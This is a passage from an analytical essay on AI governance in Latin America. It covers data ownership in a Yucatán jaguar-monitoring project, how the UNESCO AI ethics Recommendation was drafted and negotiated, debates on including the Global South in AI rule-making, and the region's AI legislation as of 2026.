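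Other policy uses are still in progress. In 2024 Panorama described the project's data as "influencing the Reserve's inclusion" in the IUCN Green List, a standard for well-run protected areas. Two years later Cervera still listed the Green List process among the year's priorities, and the update of the reserve's management plan was "advancing". In March 2026 countries in the jaguar's range adopted a regional action plan at a UN wildlife conference in Brazil. The conference organisers featured the project, and its data on how jaguars move between areas could be useful for such a plan, but it would be an overstatement to say the project brought the plan about.

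### Who holds the data

The partners explain where the data goes more clearly than who owns it. Memory cards go from the reserve to the university in Mérida. IUCN says that Huawei's cloud platforms then store and analyse the field data, while the recordings also go through Arbimon. At least three organisations besides the community therefore handle the data. C Minds calls BioScanner "open-access", which suggests that it wants outsiders to use the results. However, that label doesn't establish who may copy, sell or delete the underlying data.

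Wildlife data carries some risks, though they are less obvious than those of the health or welfare records that fAIr LAC deals with. The Yucatán Peninsula is a hotspot for illegal jaguar hunting, and a map of each jaguar's movements would help poachers as much as rangers. Cameras and microphones also record people. IUCN lists detecting illegal hunting and deforestation among the uses of the acoustic equipment, and in a place where people have long hunted and kept cattle, that means monitoring local residents. The community has good reason to want a say in who sees the recordings and how precise the public maps are.

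Dependence on Huawei's cloud creates a different problem. If the company raised its prices, changed its terms or lost interest after the current phase, the partners would have to move the data and models elsewhere. This looks manageable for now. The memory cards reach the university first, and the archive is only terabytes in size, so the university could easily keep a full copy on its own disks. The models may be harder to move, depending on how closely the students tied them to Huawei's tools.

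The risk would increase as the system expanded. State officials told Alvarez in 2023 that they wanted to extend it to other reserves, and Huawei quotes Cervera on plans for statewide monitoring. Moving a whole state's environmental records off one company's platform would be much harder than moving one reserve's. Ownership and exit terms should be settled before that expansion, and open-source software would help. The *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* recommends open-source software for the region because it lets people build local systems without proprietary licences or expensive infrastructure.

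The partners respond to such worries by saying that the community is part of the project and more than a source of labour. The summary for the Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* (2025) describes the project as "co-led with Indigenous and youth communities". At the first-year event, IUCN stressed that technology should respect the rights and values of Indigenous peoples and encourage their participation. The partners also run workshops where residents learn to operate the monitoring tools, and they present the results locally.

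Cervera gives the most developed version of this argument. She thinks that tools get their legitimacy and lasting value from the institutions and social ties around them, and that communities should be "partners, not beneficiaries". In her view, no platform will make up for weak local governance. She also says that the communities around Dzilam now have real monitoring capacity of their own, and that it needs steady investment to last.

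That is a good reply to the charge that outsiders simply put cameras in somebody else's forest, but a weaker one on control of the data. Choosing camera sites and changing memory cards gives residents influence over what the project collects, but control would also mean being able to get a copy of the data, refuse a use or keep the system going if a partner left. The partners could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing their data agreement. Cervera's request for investment also suggests that the project depends more immediately on money than on the cloud, since residents who fully owned the data would still need someone to pay for batteries, travel and analysis.

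None of these arguments can be attributed to Gómez Mont. In her signed comment, which Huawei quotes, she praises "cross-sector collaboration and the strategic use of technology" and doesn't discuss data ownership. The comment fits her general preference for working with companies and governments together.

### The 2025 article on nature finance

Gómez Mont comes closest to addressing local control in her 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, which is about conservation funding, not AI law. She argues that Latin America has a large share of the world's biodiversity, while less than 1% of financing reaches the communities that protect it. She doesn't say which financing she means, so the figure is hard to check.

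Her remedy is to treat nature as an investment. She cites an estimate that business models that benefit nature could generate $10.1 trillion a year and calls the numbers "undeniable", which is too strong for a projection. The article lists serious obstacles that keep investors away: unpredictable returns, gaps in regulation and disputes over who owns the land. Of the three, land disputes put local communities most at risk when outside money arrives.

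The article's line most relevant to data describes a UN-backed biodiversity week in Cali, Colombia, as a way of ensuring that "those who live in biodiversity-rich territories define the frameworks meant to protect them". Defining a framework goes further than taking part in one, but elsewhere in the article Gómez Mont praises a more familiar arrangement, in which Indigenous leaders, officials, scientists, entrepreneurs and investors are "at the same table". She doesn't say who decides when they disagree, and unless local people have a veto or a majority, investors could easily use their money to gain more influence than residents have through their votes.

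Applying Gómez Mont's principle in Dzilam would require C Minds and its partners to do more than they have shown so far. Residents would help write the terms on which Huawei, the university and the state hold the recordings, and would decide how much of the jaguar map the public can see. She hasn't made this connection herself, but it follows fairly naturally from what she wrote, and the project is small enough to try this approach.

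## Latin America's place in making global AI rules

In the Apolitical article, Zapata and Gomez-Mont describe three approaches to AI. In parts of Asia, states control how the technology is designed and deployed. North America leaves this mostly to companies. Europe is building a strong regulatory framework that the state enforces and businesses carry out. When the article appeared, it was unclear what Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia would do. They warn that countries in these regions must decide whether to lead or follow someone else's approach, perhaps with "no or minimum voice" in how AI changes their societies.

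### Lead or follow?

This is a good reason to write a national strategy only if the world offers just a few distinct models, a country without its own ends up following one of them, and followers have little say. The choice must also be urgent, and the article does claim that the path governments choose "today will define their place".

The idea of three models has held up worst. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) uses a list of nine approaches, including rules based on risk, rights, transparency and liability. Lawmakers usually combine several of them. Countries also borrow selectively. Peru, for example, attached a simplified version of Europe's risk categories to a law meant to promote AI, so it hardly follows the European model.

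The claim about urgency is also doubtful, since Mexico started early and lost its lead. The concern about the region's voice is better supported. In Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), civil society groups and universities from the region still complain of little representation in the bodies that write technical standards.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont never define "lead". It could mean writing rules that other countries adopt, or having rules of one's own, which is much easier. They say the Mexican government's goal in 2017 was to decide which international example to follow, which suggests a modest ambition.

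### How experts drafted the UNESCO Recommendation

According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the group of 24 experts elected Gómez Mont as one of its four vice-chairs and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as its chair. Working groups did the drafting, and Gómez Mont isn't among the six members who coordinated them, though two other vice-chairs are. No public record shows which passages she wrote or argued for.

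The experts produced their first draft in six weeks. More than 40 observers from governments and international bodies attended the online discussions in April 2020 and sent written comments. A public consultation followed that summer. UNESCO counted more than 800 online responses, about 1,000 participants in meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments. The experts began reviewing these in mid-August and finished the revised draft on 7 September. They can't have weighed 50,000 comments individually in three weeks, so UNESCO's staff presumably did much of the sorting.

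Governments then took over. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that 48 member states sent comments, which the secretariat spent two months working into the text. The first formal session, in April 2021, covered only a small part of it. Delegates held 12 more days of talks and went through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

The experts' draft and the final text differ in several places that matter for poorer countries or for people affected by AI.

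| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Final text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the most technologically advanced countries owe the least advanced | An "obligation of solidarity" | A "responsibility of solidarity" |
| International law | States should develop a legal framework for cooperation, with special attention to low- and middle-income countries | The chapter on international cooperation has no such paragraph |
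| Why countries should cooperate | So that national and commercial interests alone don't guide AI strategies | So that ethical principles guide national AI strategies |
| People subject to algorithmic decisions | They have a "right to be aware" | They "should be fully informed" |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | The paragraph on choosing AI methods doesn't mention them | AI systems should not be used for either |

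Governments ended up with weaker duties towards one another and a clearer limit on what they should do to their own people. For Latin America, the biggest loss was the legal framework. The rapporteur's report doesn't mention its removal, so it is unclear who wanted to remove it. The change to the "right to be aware" is easier to explain, because some governments didn't want to go beyond the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

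Russia proposed adding that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already understood but accepted the addition. Iran and others secured references to development in the preamble. Russia and Iran also lost many arguments, including one over deleting a reference to the "precedence" of human rights. Still, a persistent government could change the wording without being a leader in AI.

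Mexico was well placed to do the same, since its delegate, José Cruz Pineda Castillo, was one of four vice-chairs of the governments' meeting. The rapporteur attributes no amendment to Mexico or any other Latin American country, but this is weak evidence about their influence, because he or she mostly names countries that wanted an objection recorded.

### What the Recommendation asks of governments

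UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers 11 policy areas, from data to health. Member states adopted it on 23 November 2021, by acclamation according to UNESCO. Its most useful proposal is probably that governments set up a procedure for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, particularly those that public bodies use. Under the Recommendation, a public body should first ask whether AI is appropriate, and the government should prohibit any use that would violate its human rights obligations. States should also investigate harm and provide redress, and legal responsibility must always rest with people or organisations, not with the AI system.

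One paragraph directly addresses the problem Zapata and Gomez-Mont describe. Under it, states should ensure that all countries, especially poorer ones, take an active part in international discussions of AI governance. They could do this by providing funds or ensuring equal regional participation, and they should make travel easier for participants. The wording is almost unchanged from the experts' draft. It doesn't specify an amount, a deadline or which countries should pay, which may be why nobody needed to oppose it.

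The final text also encourages national and regional AI strategies, which the matching paragraph in the draft did not. This addition is consistent with what Gómez Mont and Zapata argued in 2020, but nothing connects it to either of them.

Governments face no penalty for ignoring the Recommendation. States monitor themselves, and UNESCO offers assessment methods to those that are interested. Globethics lists 14 countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean that have completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, so the Recommendation has had some practical effect. But an assessment only identifies gaps, and Mexico's found that the country had no AI strategy in force.

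### The World Economic Forum's 2022 blueprint

The blueprint on equity and inclusion is mainly for organisations. The World Economic Forum says members of its council on AI for Humanity spent 10 months mapping risks of bias through meetings and interviews. They examined both the AI life cycle, which includes design, development, deployment and use, and the wider ecosystem of companies, public bodies and communities around that work.

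Going stage by stage makes sense because bias can enter at several points. A team may choose the wrong problem, train a system on records that leave people out, or deploy it among people it was never tested on. Each mistake needs a different remedy and often a different person to notice it.

The governance proposals mostly concern who takes part in building and overseeing AI. The Forum wants managers, development teams and decision-makers in business and government to plan for inclusion from the start. *Establish diverse partnerships and training populations*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says the blueprint recommends four ways to make AI teams more diverse. The first is to widen career paths by employing people from non-traditional backgrounds.

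Employers can change their hiring without waiting for a new law, but this does not affect which countries own the computing power or set the standards. Like the UNESCO text, the blueprint is a collective, non-binding document. The World Economic Forum says the blueprint is meant to guide organisations.

There is little evidence that Gómez Mont chaired the council. Her World Economic Forum profile lists her UNESCO and IEEE work but not the post. ITIF describes her as a former chair, however, and this may well be right, because people seldom invent such posts in speaker biographies.

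The dates are another reason for doubt. If the 10 months ran up to publication in June 2022, the work began around September 2021, when, according to Hayes, the council's 2020–21 term ended. Someone who chaired only that term would have seen little of the work.

### Does a seat for an expert give a region power?

Drafting gives experts some influence, mainly because everyone else has to respond to their text. In the UNESCO talks, the chair asked governments to propose only important, substantive amendments, and many delegates withdrew theirs when nobody supported them. Disputed paragraphs on harm and proportionality went through in their original form. UNESCO's secretariat had already revised that version, however, so the experts shared this advantage with its staff.

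The advantage ended when governments disagreed strongly, because an independent expert can persuade but can't vote or withhold a country's consent. The experts' chair explained a passage on law and ethics at the governments' meeting, but delegates still insisted on putting human rights law clearly first.

The newest international body, a 40-member scientific panel on AI, has the same limit. The UN General Assembly appointed it in February 2026 for three years. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists experts from Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Saint Kitts and Nevis among its members. The United Nations says members serve "in their personal capacity" and will provide independent assessments. A Chilean on the panel can make sure it considers evidence from Chile, but does not speak for the Chilean government.

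Seats for governments help more, but they don't guarantee influence. Mexico belongs to the OECD and joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group with expert working groups. Some of the experts Mexico nominated to the partnership later helped write *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). It concludes that many countries of the Global South supply natural resources, data, cheap labour and consumers but lack a leading place in global AI governance. That conclusion deserves some weight because some of the people who reached it had seats in the partnership.

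### Three answers to exclusion

Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that says its posts represent only their authors' views. The piece is addressed to governments in rich countries. She grants that small groups agree faster, that a few countries produce most advanced AI, and that rules agreed among a few can spread later, as Europe's data protection law did.

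She replies that AI capabilities spread too. If one country failed to stop the publication of software useful for making biological weapons, the whole world would be exposed. Countries that help shape an agreement early are more likely to stay committed to it. Adan cites two failed economic agreements, on investment and on counterfeiting, where exclusion seems to have caused mistrust. She adds that excluded countries may join rival coalitions and have useful expertise, and that people affected by rules should have a say in them.

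Most of this case rests on what rich countries stand to gain. That may be the argument most likely to persuade them, but it gives a country influence only where its cooperation matters to them. A small state with no role in the AI supply chain would have to rely mainly on the ethical argument.

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, is much less satisfied with inclusion and describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include more people while the harm continues and the same people keep control of money, agendas and decisions. The initiatives Png discusses include those of UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the IEEE, and Gómez Mont has worked with all three organizations. Png says such initiatives have neglected subjects such as who owns digital infrastructure, how companies treat low-paid data workers, and why firms test products where legal protection is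 weak.

Png wants people from the Global South to challenge governance that excludes them, define harms from their own experience, and develop alternatives such as "co-governance", which would shift power towards affected communities. Png also warns that governments in the South don't always represent their citizens, citing Kenyan rights groups that went to court over their government's digital identity system. This makes it harder to treat a region as having a single view. Png's criticism is stronger than the remedy, because Png is less clear about how a global body would share decisions when communities and governments disagree.

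Ricaurte and colleagues want Mexico to have a "sovereign" AI policy, one that starts from the country's own priorities, needs and rights. It would include a strategy, responsible institutions, budgets, indicators and ways to repair harm. They call for public computing infrastructure, rules on police and military uses of AI, and penalties for privacy violations. They also want Mexico to decide which parts of the AI industry it should try to occupy, from collecting data to building finished systems.

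Under their proposal, the state would work with companies, universities and think tanks, which would take part on equal terms with groups that earlier initiatives had left out, such as Indigenous people, people with disabilities and platform workers. This would correct a weakness of Mexico's earlier coalition, which drew mostly on people already working in the field. The difficulty is cost, because the 14 main recommendations include heavy spending on computing, education and research but aren't ranked by priority.

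A defender of multistakeholder work could reply that the realistic alternative to a weak role is often no role, and that people who had no part in writing a non-binding text can still use it. Campaigners can point out that their own government agreed to the UNESCO Recommendation, for example. Ricaurte and colleagues themselves want Mexican policy to align with it, and the organisations behind the 2026 statement also cite it.

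Gómez Mont hasn't made this reply in any of her published texts. Her profile only lists the aims of making the ethical debate "more inclusive" and connecting Latin America to "meaningful AI governance processes". I think the reply is right about texts, but it doesn't address Png's argument about infrastructure and labour, where a well-worded principle changes little unless somebody funds or enforces it.

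### The region in 2026

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Globethics statement to the Dialogue combines contributions from 30 civil society organisations and academic institutions, based in ten countries or working across Latin America. They prepared it through a survey, a webinar and a meeting held during a regional ministerial summit on AI ethics. These organisations can't speak for the region's governments, but their statement gives a good idea of what organised civil society there wants.

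They want participation to be a binding condition of AI governance, with access to information, protection against reprisals and the power to request audits when there are serious risks. They also want public money to pay for sustained representation at the ISO, the ITU and the IEEE, which set technical standards, and developers of the most advanced models to help finance the digitisation of Indigenous and creole languages.

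The statement also asks for binding international instruments, roughly what the UNESCO experts' draft had sought in a paragraph that was later removed. In particular, it urges states to ratify the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. That might bring enforceable duties sooner than negotiating a new treaty, though it would mean joining one drawn up under a European organisation. The signatories evidently want both good binding rules and a part in writing them.

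Gutiérrez and Hurtado counted 716 domestic laws, regulations and proposals on AI in 23 Latin American countries and territories by 3 July 2026. More than 80% dated from 2023 or later. Brazil had 212 and Mexico 126. Only 113 had been approved, while 423 were still in progress and 165 had been shelved. The count includes 82 measures that barely mention AI. Gutiérrez doubts that legislatures have the capacity to debate so many bills seriously.

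Fewer than half of these measures are general AI laws. The largest group consists of 268 measures that each deal with AI in one area, such as criminal or labour law. This approach may suit countries with limited capacity, since a short reform can address a known problem without creating a new regulator.

Chile's general AI bill, largely modelled on the European Union's AI Act, now has little political chance of passing. The country's transparency council found that algorithms were allocating some social benefits without people knowing or being able to claim them. The finding led to ways for people to appeal and ask for an explanation. A 2022 law also lets labour inspectors examine the algorithms of delivery and transport platforms, but Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile knew of no such inspection.

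Peru took the opposite route, passing a short law to promote AI in 2023 and approving a national strategy only in April 2026. The law's detailed regulation took effect in January 2026, with obligations phased in until 2030. It bans some uses and restricts high-risk ones, but the required impact assessment is voluntary for private companies. The lead authority can't inspect or penalise these companies, so several other agencies are responsible for enforcement in the private sector.

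Peru was the first country in Latin America to pass an AI law, but it will still depend on an international standards body for the details. Its rules will rely on technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI systems.
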